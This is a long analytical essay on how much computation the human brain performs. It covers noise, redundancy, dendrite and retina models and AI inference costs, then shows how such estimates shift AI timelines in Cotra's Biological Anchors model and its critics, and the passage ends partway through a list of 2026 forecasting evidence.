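A signal of up to 100 ions has about ten distinguishable levels, or 3.3 bits. Each additional bit needs four times as many ions, so eight bits would need about 65,000. Pumping out each ion takes one ATP molecule. At 10^15 synaptic events per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, eight-bit signals would use about a third of the brain's ATP. This suggests that models of such signals can use low-precision numbers, although a neuron can get a more precise value by averaging over many events.

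Noise limits precision more directly than it limits the number of operations, but it also makes long computations harder. If the 10^16 operations per spike in the highest microtubule estimate were ATP-driven steps and one in 500 million went wrong, there would be about 20 million errors per spike. The neuron would have to tolerate them or use more energy to correct them.

Neurons are noisier than thermal motion alone would make them, and Karbowski notes that thermal noise is not the most important kind at the level of the whole cell. Markus Meister suggested to Open Philanthropy that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent one variable because a single neuron can't do so reliably, a problem silicon doesn't have. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who reported that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If much of that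 redundancy exists only to overcome noise, a digital model could replace many neurons with a few numbers, and even the standard estimate might be too high.

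## Reproducing a neuron's mechanism versus matching what it achieves

Most high estimates of the brain's computing power come from counting the operations a computer would need to imitate a mechanism, such as NMDA currents, protein states or tubulin switches. But a simulation that reproduced every neuron's signals might use far more computation than the brain's tasks require. People with low and high estimates disagree mainly about how much more it would use.

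Carlsmith uses a hurricane to illustrate the problem. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean the hurricane can be used to do a supercomputer's work. Similarly, researchers needed a large network to predict a simulated rat neuron's spikes, but the neuron can't necessarily do everything such a network can. Some of what makes a neuron hard to predict may be useless to the animal.

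### Estimating a chip's power from its transistors

Counting parts greatly overestimates the computing power of the V100, a processor that engineers understand well. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is about 200,000 times too high.

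At 10^14 FLOP/s, the chip completes about 100,000 FLOP per tick, or one for every 200,000 transistors. Groups of transistors multiply and add numbers, while others store or move them. A replacement chip only has to get the same answers, so its designer can ignore what each transistor in the original does.

Carlsmith also describes a simulation of the 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers. The original ran at about a million cycles per second. Michael Steil and others simulated its transistors on a computer that ran at about a billion cycles per second, but the simulated chip ran at only 1,000. To match the original's speed, the computer would have had to run at a trillion cycles per second, a million times as fast as the original chip.

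If the V100's factor of 200,000 also applied to neurons, the estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from the seven-layer network would fall to 10^16. But there is no reason to expect the same factor, since the parts of a brain don't correspond neatly to the parts of a chip.

The comparison may also make estimates too low. Engineers design transistors to be either on or off, and ignore every other detail inside them. Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that digital computers get their speed and reliability this way. Nothing required neurons to evolve this way, so they may use details that an engineer would suppress. A single physical event can also do the work of many transistors. For example, an analogue circuit can add two numbers by letting two currents flow into one wire.

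Carlsmith accepts that counting parts can produce estimates that are too low as well as too high. If nobody knows how a system works, a simple description of it may leave out something essential. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 how hard it is to find the right level of description. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in it, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a living brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data, but not how the chip organises its processing.

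### Redundancy in groups of neurons

Wärnberg and Kumar reported that about ten variables can describe the activity of thousands of neurons. If so, a model may not need to represent every neuron separately. Suppose ten variables were enough for every 1,000 neurons. A model of the whole brain would then need 10^9 variables, and updating each one 1,000 times a second, at 1,000 FLOP per update, would take 10^15 FLOP/s. That would allow for very complicated interactions within and between groups of neurons without exceeding Carlsmith's central estimate.

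However, the number of variables may depend on what the animal is doing. Laboratory animals usually perform very simple tasks, such as choosing between two options, and these might need only a few variables even in a circuit capable of much more. Carlsmith wrote that redundancy would have been his top priority with more time.

About 30 neurons produce the rhythms that control the stomach muscles of a crab or lobster. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different versions produced nearly the same rhythm, so a model doesn't have to copy one particular set of biological details. Carlsmith suspected that a programmer could generate the rhythms without modelling neurons at all.

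But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told him that its biological mechanisms also help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most computer models can't do. A researcher who tested a model only on steady rhythms would conclude that it was complete. Stephen Baccus, who models the retina, similarly noted that a model of vision could match a neuron's responses closely on average and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes.

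Researchers sometimes know what a neuron's complicated machinery is for. Locusts, for example, have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. The electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body appear to compute logarithms, sums and products. A programmer who knows this can calculate the result with a few operations instead of simulating the ion channels.

### Two ways to estimate the retina's computing power

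The retina allows a direct comparison between imitating neurons and performing their function. Moravec's estimate covers only detecting edges and motion, while the networks trained on retinal recordings predict the cells' spikes. Carlsmith scaled both kinds of estimate up to the whole brain by mass, volume, neuron count, synapse count and energy use, so the last column gives wide ranges.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the brain |
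|---|---|---|
| Moravec: detecting edges and motion | 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues: predicting spikes | 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Batty and colleagues: predicting spikes | 10^14 | 10^17 to 10^20 |

Predicting spikes takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as detecting edges and motion. Part of the gap exists because Moravec left out other things the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, adapting to changes in brightness and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. Carlsmith doubted that these functions explained the whole gap. He thought the networks that predict spikes might be larger than necessary, and he was unsure how their computation would scale from a few cells to an entire retina.

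Image classifiers are another reason to think the networks are larger than the retina's tasks require. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, includes the right label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s for ten pictures a second. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network would need twice as much to predict the spikes of 2,500 retinal cells, which do only the first stage of visual processing, as they respond to a much smaller black-and-white image of 50 × 50 pixels.

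But people use vision for much more than labelling photographs, including judging distances, predicting movement and seeing how they could use an object. Image classifiers of that period also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. In one test with everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, their performance fell by 40% to 45%. The classifier's 10^10 FLOP/s is therefore good evidence about one visual task but not about the whole visual system.

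### What model dendrites can achieve

Researchers can also give a tree-shaped model of a neuron a useful task and see how well it does. Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, built an artificial neuron in which signals from the pixels of an image pass through a branching tree. Each junction adds two weighted signals and applies a nonlinear function, until one output remains. (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.)

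They tested the model on seven collections of images. From each, they chose the two categories that a linear classifier, which works much like a point neuron, distinguished least accurately. They also tested neurons with up to 32 trees. Every tree received the same image, because one axon often forms several synapses on the same cell. The table shows accuracy on five of the collections, where guessing would score about 50%. The ordinary network has one hidden layer and nearly the same number of adjustable weights as the 32 trees.

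| Images | Linear classifier | One tree | 32 trees | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87.5 | 92.2 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Clothing | 67.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Handwritten letters | 58.2 | 85.2 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| House numbers | 51.9 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Colour photographs | 52.5 | 56.1 | 57.8 | 56.5 |

These results are good evidence that nonlinear dendrites could make a neuron more useful than a point neuron. The claim in the paper's summary that such dendrites can "readily solve" these image problems is too strong. Even 32 trees did little better than guessing on colour photographs, and the digit task was only to tell a 3 from a 5.

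The results don't support a high compute estimate either. For images of 1,024 pixels, 32 trees have 65,504 weights and need about 130,000 FLOP per image, less than a hundredth of what the seven-layer network uses to imitate one millisecond of a rat neuron's activity. An ordinary network with the same number of weights usually did about as well or better. One with two hidden units and one output scored 95.5% on the digits, compared with 92.2% for a single tree of the same size. So one dendritic neuron could replace several point neurons on these tasks, but it generally wasn't more accurate with the same number of weights.

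The model is also more flexible than a real neuron in some ways. It has 32 copies of every input, while Jones and Kording cite a measurement of about four synapses from one axon onto each receiving cell. They also allow negative weights between branches, although these weights represent electrical resistance, which can't be negative. *Backpropagation Neural Tree (2022)* extends the approach to irregular trees and to tasks with more than two categories.

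Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) found a bigger advantage when they built whole networks of dendritic neurons (*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*). Each dendrite received only part of the image and passed its output to a single cell body. These networks matched the best accuracy of ordinary, fully connected networks with a tenth to a thousandth as many weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their best accuracy with these partial inputs was 57%, against 49% for the ordinary networks.

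This could support a higher or a lower estimate, depending on the question. If every synapse in a dendritic network does the work of 10 to 1,000 ordinary weights, an AI system made of ordinary units might need 10 to 1,000 times as much computation as we would estimate by counting synapses. But someone who knew this could run the dendritic network instead and avoid the extra computation. The advantage would matter for predicting how much computation the first human-built systems will need, but it wouldn't raise the number of FLOP/s that would be enough with the right software.

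The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Fully connected networks are a weak standard for image tasks, and those in the experiment overfitted, learning quirks of the training images that didn't carry over to new ones. Convolutional networks, which also process small parts of an image, have long exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10. When Chavlis and Poirazi compared their networks with others that had random sparse connections and the same partial view of the image, the difference shrank, so much of the benefit came from having fewer connections rather than from the tree shape.

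All these experiments used artificial neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more decisive test, which was to teach a real layer 5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Nobody appears to have done this, and it would be very difficult because researchers can't control all of a neuron's synapses at once. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence that simple neuron models miss important abilities, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could learn such a task.

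### How much computation AI systems use to run

In 2020, Carlsmith had to qualify his estimates with "given the right software" because no software could do most of what people do. AI systems can now do some of the hardest intellectual work, so forecasters can compare the computation these systems use with estimates for the brain.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, it multiplies each of its active parameters, the weights it uses for that token, by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two FLOP per active parameter. Many models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024 that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token.

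Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the calculation below assumes that these models have between 10^11 and 10^12 active parameters, well above DeepSeek-V3's number. At 100 tokens a second, one copy needs:

2 × 10^11 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

2 × 10^12 × 100 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This is near the bottom of the standard range and between a fiftieth and a fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate. It is the rate for a model that writes about 75 words a second, roughly 30 times as fast as people talk.

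The calculation leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with earlier ones. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each representing a token with 10,000 numbers. With 100,000 earlier tokens, a standard form of attention takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per new token. That would triple the total for a model with 10^11 active parameters and raise it by about a fifth for one with 10^12.

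### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The determinant is a standard quantity in algebra, computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, it is ad − bc. The permanent uses the same formula with a plus in place of the minus, giving ad + bc. For larger grids, every minus sign in the determinant's formula likewise becomes a plus.

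This small change makes the calculation much harder. The number of steps needed to compute the determinant of an n × n grid grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Anthropic's proof implies that the permanent needs at least about exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) steps, where *c* is a constant, and OpenAI's implies the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n. Since the late 1970s, researchers had seen the problem as an easier one to try before proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

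In the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) writes that an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI's paper also came with a formal proof. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher cited in the report, thought the result went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

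Suppose a project like this ran 1,000 copies of a model at once for a week, each using 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Together they would use 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP over the week. The table shows how long a single brain would take to do the same amount of computation under different estimates of its computing power.

| Brain compute estimate | FLOP/s | Time for one brain to do 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
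|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 3.8 years |
| Top of the standard range | 10^17 | 2 weeks |
| Compact neuron model, scaled up for the human cortex | 3 × 10^18 | 11 hours |
| Seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 1 minute |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, the proof would have taken about as much computation as a mathematician's brain does in four years, which is plausible for a problem this hard. By the highest estimate in the table, it would have taken only as much as a brain does in one minute, although human mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 40 years. Even if the AI project used a hundred times as much computation as assumed here, that would equal less than two hours of brain activity by the highest estimate. Either the AI's methods are far more efficient than the brain's, or most of the computation in the highest estimate doesn't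 contribute to mathematics. In both cases, matching people at this kind of work doesn't require 10^21 FLOP/s.

The model learned from centuries of human mathematics, so human brains had already done much of the computation, but human mathematicians also learn from earlier work rather than rediscovering algebra. The figures leave out training, which affects when people can build such a system but not how much computation it needs to run.

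Another objection is that brains didn't evolve to do mathematics. If most human intelligence is unconscious, as Moravec argued, a machine could outperform mathematicians using a small fraction of the brain's useful computing power. This is the best reason not to treat the VP ≠ VNP proofs as evidence about the whole brain.

The proofs are still strong evidence about reasoning in language and symbols. In 2020, Carlsmith gave three examples of what a system matching the brain should be able to do: solve a complex software problem within an hour, review a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and get a perfect score on the Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. Proving VP ≠ VNP is well beyond the Putnam. For this kind of work, computation inside neurons can't be a reason to think computers need more FLOP/s than they already have.

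### Learning from little data

People learn language from far less text than AI systems do. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 330 million, less than a thirty-thousandth as many. The gap is similar in games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, trained on about 5 million games against itself. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

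Brains learn from far less data than language models do, and complex molecular machinery at synapses might help them do so. But this gap isn't specific evidence for computation inside neurons, because other differences could also help explain it. Even on the standard estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain has much more computation to use on each word. A person who encounters 30,000 words per waking day gets one about every two seconds, during which the brain does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used a few times 10^11 FLOP per word in training, thousands of times less. People also learn from sight, sound and touch, and evolution has prepared their brains for some of what they learn.

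### Physical skill

A machine's proof of a theorem is no evidence that a machine with the same computing power could perform surgery or climb a tree. Much of the brain is involved in movement. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total. A very small number of people have no cerebellum. Reports describe some with mild or no cognitive impairment and others with severe impairment, and many had trouble with movement.

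An AI system that only reasons may therefore not need the work of most of the brain's neurons. But Carlsmith warns against reducing the estimate by 80% for such a system, because the cerebellum accounts for only about 10% of the brain's mass and less than 10% of its energy use. For the same reason, including the cerebellum for a system that also moves should not raise the estimate much, unless cells in the cerebellum do far more computation per unit of energy than cells in the cortex.

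Christiano expected that the brain does at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If he is right, those tasks determine how much computing power a machine needs to match everything a person can do. Skilled movement is a reasonable place to look for such tasks. Poor performance by robots would still be weak evidence for a high estimate, since it could also come from a lack of training data, touch sensors or dexterous hands.

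## How a higher brain estimate changes a forecast date

If physical skill, or anything else AI systems still do badly, depends on computation inside neurons, a forecast based on the standard brain estimate may give a date that is too early. But the computation available for training AI has been growing several-fold a year, so even a thousandfold error in that estimate usually changes the date by years rather than decades.

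### Cotra's Biological Anchors model

The best-known method for turning a brain compute estimate into a date is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The main version of her calculation has five steps:

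1. Take a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, based on Carlsmith's work.
2. Multiply by ten, because human designs may be less efficient than brains. The AI model then runs at 10^16 FLOP/s.
3. Work out how many parameters a model of that size would have. From the large networks of 2020, Cotra estimated about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
4. Calculate how much computation it takes to train that many parameters.
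5. Find the year when a company or government could afford that much computation.

The fourth step uses this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

*F* is the model's running speed in FLOP/s, and *P* is its number of parameters. The model needs K × P^0.8 training examples, where *K* is a constant. Cotra took the exponent of about 0.8 from research on how the need for data grows with a network's size. *H* is the horizon length, the number of seconds the model has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run research projects might get none for months.

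Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges, with midpoints of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. For the middle range, her results imply roughly 10^14 training examples:

10^16 FLOP/s × 32,000 seconds × 10^14 examples ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took only about 10^23 FLOP to train. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the forecasting model for general readers, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

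The fifth step depends on three trends: computing gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, and better algorithms reduce how much of it they need. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050. Karnofsky puts the model's probability at more than 10% by 2036 and about 80% by 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

### How strongly each anchor depends on the brain

Cotra combined six hypotheses about how much compute training would require, each tied to a biological quantity, or anchor. In the table, *e* is how many orders of magnitude the training compute rises when the brain estimate rises by one order of magnitude. The training figures assume 2020 algorithms.

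| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 1 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 1.8 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 1 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 1.8 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 0 or 1 |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that training would take even more than the evolution anchor suggests.

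In the neural-network versions, the brain estimate enters the formula twice. If the estimate rises tenfold, the model runs at ten times as many FLOP/s and has ten times as many parameters. It then needs about 6.3 times as many examples (10^0.8), so the training compute rises about 63-fold (10^1.8). These versions have 65% of the total probability, so most of Cotra's forecast is quite sensitive to the brain estimate. The sensitivity may be even higher than she thought, because researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the training data for language models should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which would make *e* equal to 2.

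The genome anchor fixes the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes of information in the human genome, so a higher brain estimate raises only the running speed. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach about age 32, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied that by 1,000 because AI systems learn less efficiently than children. She then raised the result by about another factor of ten, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already.

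The evolution anchor uses the total computation performed by our ancestors' nervous systems, not an estimate for the human brain. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode (a tiny worm) and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, they would have performed 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. This figure stays the same if the extra computation occurs only in large mammalian neurons, but it rises a thousandfold if worm neurons also do a thousand times more computation than estimates based on their synapses.

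### Calculating the delay

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, it gains log10(g) orders of magnitude a year. A rise of *k* orders of magnitude in the brain estimate raises the training requirement by k × e orders of magnitude, so the delay is:

Years = k × e / log10(g)

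For a thousandfold rise, *k* is 3. The delay then depends on how fast effective compute grows, which forecasters have disagreed about. In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander writes that Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and that actual growth was 10.7-fold.

The lower figure may still be too high for most of the period Cotra covered. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's assumptions from 2025 onwards. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Together, these give growth of only 2.1-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

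| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay if e = 1 | Delay if e = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold (recent years) | 2.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 3.6-fold (the review's figure for Cotra) | 5.4 years | 9.7 years |
| 2.1-fold to 2.6-fold (Cotra's inputs after 2025) | 7 to 9 years | 13 to 17 years |
| 2-fold | 10 years | 18 years |

Recent growth may not last. Developers can't keep multiplying their spending on a training run once it takes up a noticeable share of the economy, and Cotra's forecast caps this spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Once they use a large share of the world's AI chips, they can expand only as fast as total production does. The industry's yearly capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion.

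A slowdown would matter most if it came just before AI developers reached the original target. If the standard estimate implies transformative AI in 2030 and growth falls to twofold a year from then on, a thousandfold rise in the brain estimate would add 10 to 18 years, because all the extra growth would happen at the slower rate.

Growth assumptions can change the date even if the brain estimate stays the same. Hadshar's analysis used forecasts from a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. Putting the superforecasters' median figures for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, with her training requirements unchanged, moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. Some of those figures soon proved wrong. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million,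 but by 2023 a run had already cost more.

The formula gives the delay for a forecaster who is certain of the higher estimate. One who gives a thousandfold rise a 10% chance should add a tenth of that delay to the average date. For the neural-network anchors, that is about six months at 10.7-fold growth and about a year at 3.6-fold growth. Cotra used a wide range of brain estimates, so her forecast already includes some of this uncertainty.

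### Delays for dendrites, molecules and quantum effects

The next table adds each mechanism's computation to Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The lower number in each range is for *e* = 1 and the higher is for *e* = 1.8.

| Mechanism | FLOP/s added | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendrites, plausible: compact model of a rat neuron | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2 to 4 years | 4 to 7 years |
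| Dendrites, high: the same model scaled up for human neurons | 3 × 10^18 | 3 to 6 years | 6 to 11 years |
| Dendrites, extreme: seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 6 to 11 years | 11 to 20 years |
| Molecular signalling, plausible: Bhalla's estimate | 10^17 | 2 to 4 years | 4 to 6 years |
| Molecular signalling, extreme: simulating the metabolome | 10^25 | 10 to 17 years | 18 to 32 years |
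| Learning, plausible: updates when neurons fire | 10^16 | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Learning, extreme: twelve variables per synapse every millisecond | 6 × 10^19 | 5 to 8 years | 9 to 15 years |
| Microtubules, plausible: a few slow influences on each neuron | 10^14 | under a month | under two months |
| Microtubules, extreme: every tubulin switching | 10^27 | 12 to 21 years | 22 to 39 years |
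| Nuclear spins, plausible: correlated noise | 10^14 | under a month | under two months |

There is no extreme figure for nuclear spins because the computation needed to simulate entangled qubits has no useful upper limit.

The total delay is less than the sum of the delays for each mechanism, because once one mechanism has raised the estimate a hundredfold, another of the same size only doubles it. All the plausible additions together come to about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding them to Cotra's 10^15 raises her estimate by 2.4 orders of magnitude, which means a delay of 2 to 4 years at recent growth rates, or 4 to 8 at the slower rate. This is hardly more than the delay for dendrites alone.

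The longest delays would matter to anyone planning for advanced AI, but they depend on the weakest estimates, which probably include far more operations than a model would need. The high figure for dendrites deserves more weight than those estimates, because nobody yet knows how small a network could imitate a human neuron.

### Forecasters who expected neural complexity to delay AI

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers made the most direct argument that the complexity of neurons implies a late forecast date. In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, he followed a signal through a neuron and compared each stage, including the electrical events in dendrites, with part of a convolutional network. From this, he estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s. He also argued that supercomputers would improve more slowly than people expected, partly because moving data limits them more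 than arithmetic does. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence, was unlikely this century.

Later developments have weakened the hardware part of this argument. A million processors that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s have a combined peak of 10^21 FLOP/s, and AI companies are now building data centres on roughly that scale. Dettmers was right that data movement keeps real performance below the peak, but only by a modest factor that wouldn't take decades of progress to make up.

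Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power also fits poorly with what AI systems can do. One copy of a leading model probably runs at no more than a few times 10^14 FLOP/s. If the human brain performs 10^21 FLOP/s and other brains scale with their number of neurons, a honeybee's brain, with about a million neurons, would perform about 10^16. An AI system that can help prove a famous conjecture would have a few hundredths of the computing power of a bee. FLOP/s on his scale are therefore a poor guide to when machines can reason, though brains may do a great deal that such systems can't.

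Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) used neural complexity as one part of a longer argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than it costs to hire a person. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. For example, they gave a 60% chance that researchers would invent the necessary algorithms and a 70% chance that regulation would not derail progress. Multiplying the ten estimates gave a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

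"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of a list of steps to reach a total of 0.4%. The complexity of neurons mainly affects the least likely step, a 16% chance that the computing needed to do a person's work would cost less than $25 an hour. That estimate reflects the possibility that matching a brain might take much more computation than simple neuron models suggest. Even if this step were certain, the total would rise only to 2.5%, so most of the scepticism comes from the rest of the forecast. Multiplying many probabilities also tends to produce a very low total if the forecaster underestimates how often the same developments would make several steps succeed together.

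It is too early to score a forecast about 2043, and robots still can't do most physical work. But for reasoning, the cost of computing has not been the obstacle the forecast predicted. In Cotra's original figures for 2020, a V100 rented for about $1 an hour and ran in practice at about a third of its peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s. At that price, 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $6 an hour, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, cost about $30. A brain estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s would have cost about $30,000 an hour. The cost condition is therefore hard to meet only if the remaining tasks need far more computation than the standard estimate allows.

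### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He compared it to noticing that the brain uses 20 watts and predicting that AI will arrive when people can supply 20 watts to a computer. He argued that the amount of computation a machine needs depends on its algorithms, so how much of a resource the brain uses shows little about how much a very different design will use. If better methods keep appearing, the amount of computation needed to train AI with 2020 methods may never matter.

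Yudkowsky also pointed to the poor track record of earlier forecasts. Moravec had forecast AI from the brain's computing power. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, explains Yudkowsky's view that this failed because Moravec ignored the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought that amount lay between the computation in a human childhood and that in the whole of evolution, a range of 17 orders of magnitude on Cotra's numbers. He also cited "Platt's Law", a half-joking rule that people always predict AI about 30 years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's forecast, published in 2020 with a median of 2050, fits this rule.

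In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that the comparison with earlier forecasts does little to undermine Cotra's. He saw the model as one tool for thinking about dates, more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. This defence is reasonable, but it makes computation inside neurons more important in one respect, because the highest credible estimate matters more than the central one when a forecaster uses the brain to argue that some amount of computation is surely enough.

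Events have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. The Astral Codex Ten review finds that, as Cotra expected, no new approach has replaced deep learning and progress has stayed smooth and measurable in effective compute. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it, and that now looks right.

His objection applies to high brain estimates as much as to low ones. If the brain's computing power is a poor guide to what a different design needs, then discovering that neurons are a thousand times more complex than assumed should hardly change the forecast. Dettmers's argument for a late date relies even more on the link between brains and machines than Cotra's does, because he used a single estimate while she spread her probability over several anchors.

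### Why Cotra's date was too late

Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress, not in her estimate of the brain's computation. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. She also left out the growing length of training runs, which increased the computation further. The review found her forecasts of spending growth and the falling price of computing close.

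Cotra based the algorithm forecast mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. She warned that she had spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones such as that image test.

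The review puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and Cotra's target at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold would close it in about 12. Correcting the error in the growth rate therefore moves the date ten years earlier, which is almost the same as the delay from a thousandfold rise in the brain estimate at the slower rate. The choice of anchor mattered much less. The forecast barely changes when the review keeps only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

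Observations of AI systems can replace the brain estimate in a forecast. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 and got about 2030. About half of that change came from faster growth, and the rest came from lowering the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Crox got the new requirement by estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then adding the further computation that Davidson thought full automation would take.

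Once a forecaster sets the requirement this way, a higher brain estimate no longer changes it. The estimate of 2.5% is rough, and the computation needed to get from there to full automation is a guess based partly on comparisons between animals with different brain sizes. But both numbers concern how AI systems improve with training, which developers can observe, rather than how many FLOP it takes to match a neuron.

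### What forecasters use in 2026

Current forecasts rely mostly on how quickly AI systems are improving at real work. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues maintain, is a detailed example. Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025. Their model still tracks effective compute, but it no longer uses the brain to determine how much is needed. It predicts when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, and in 2026 it used three kinds of evidence:

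- **Task length.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled person if an AI system can complete it half the time. The forecasters extend the trend to the length they think full automation requires, but nobody knows what that length is, or whether any particular length would be enough.
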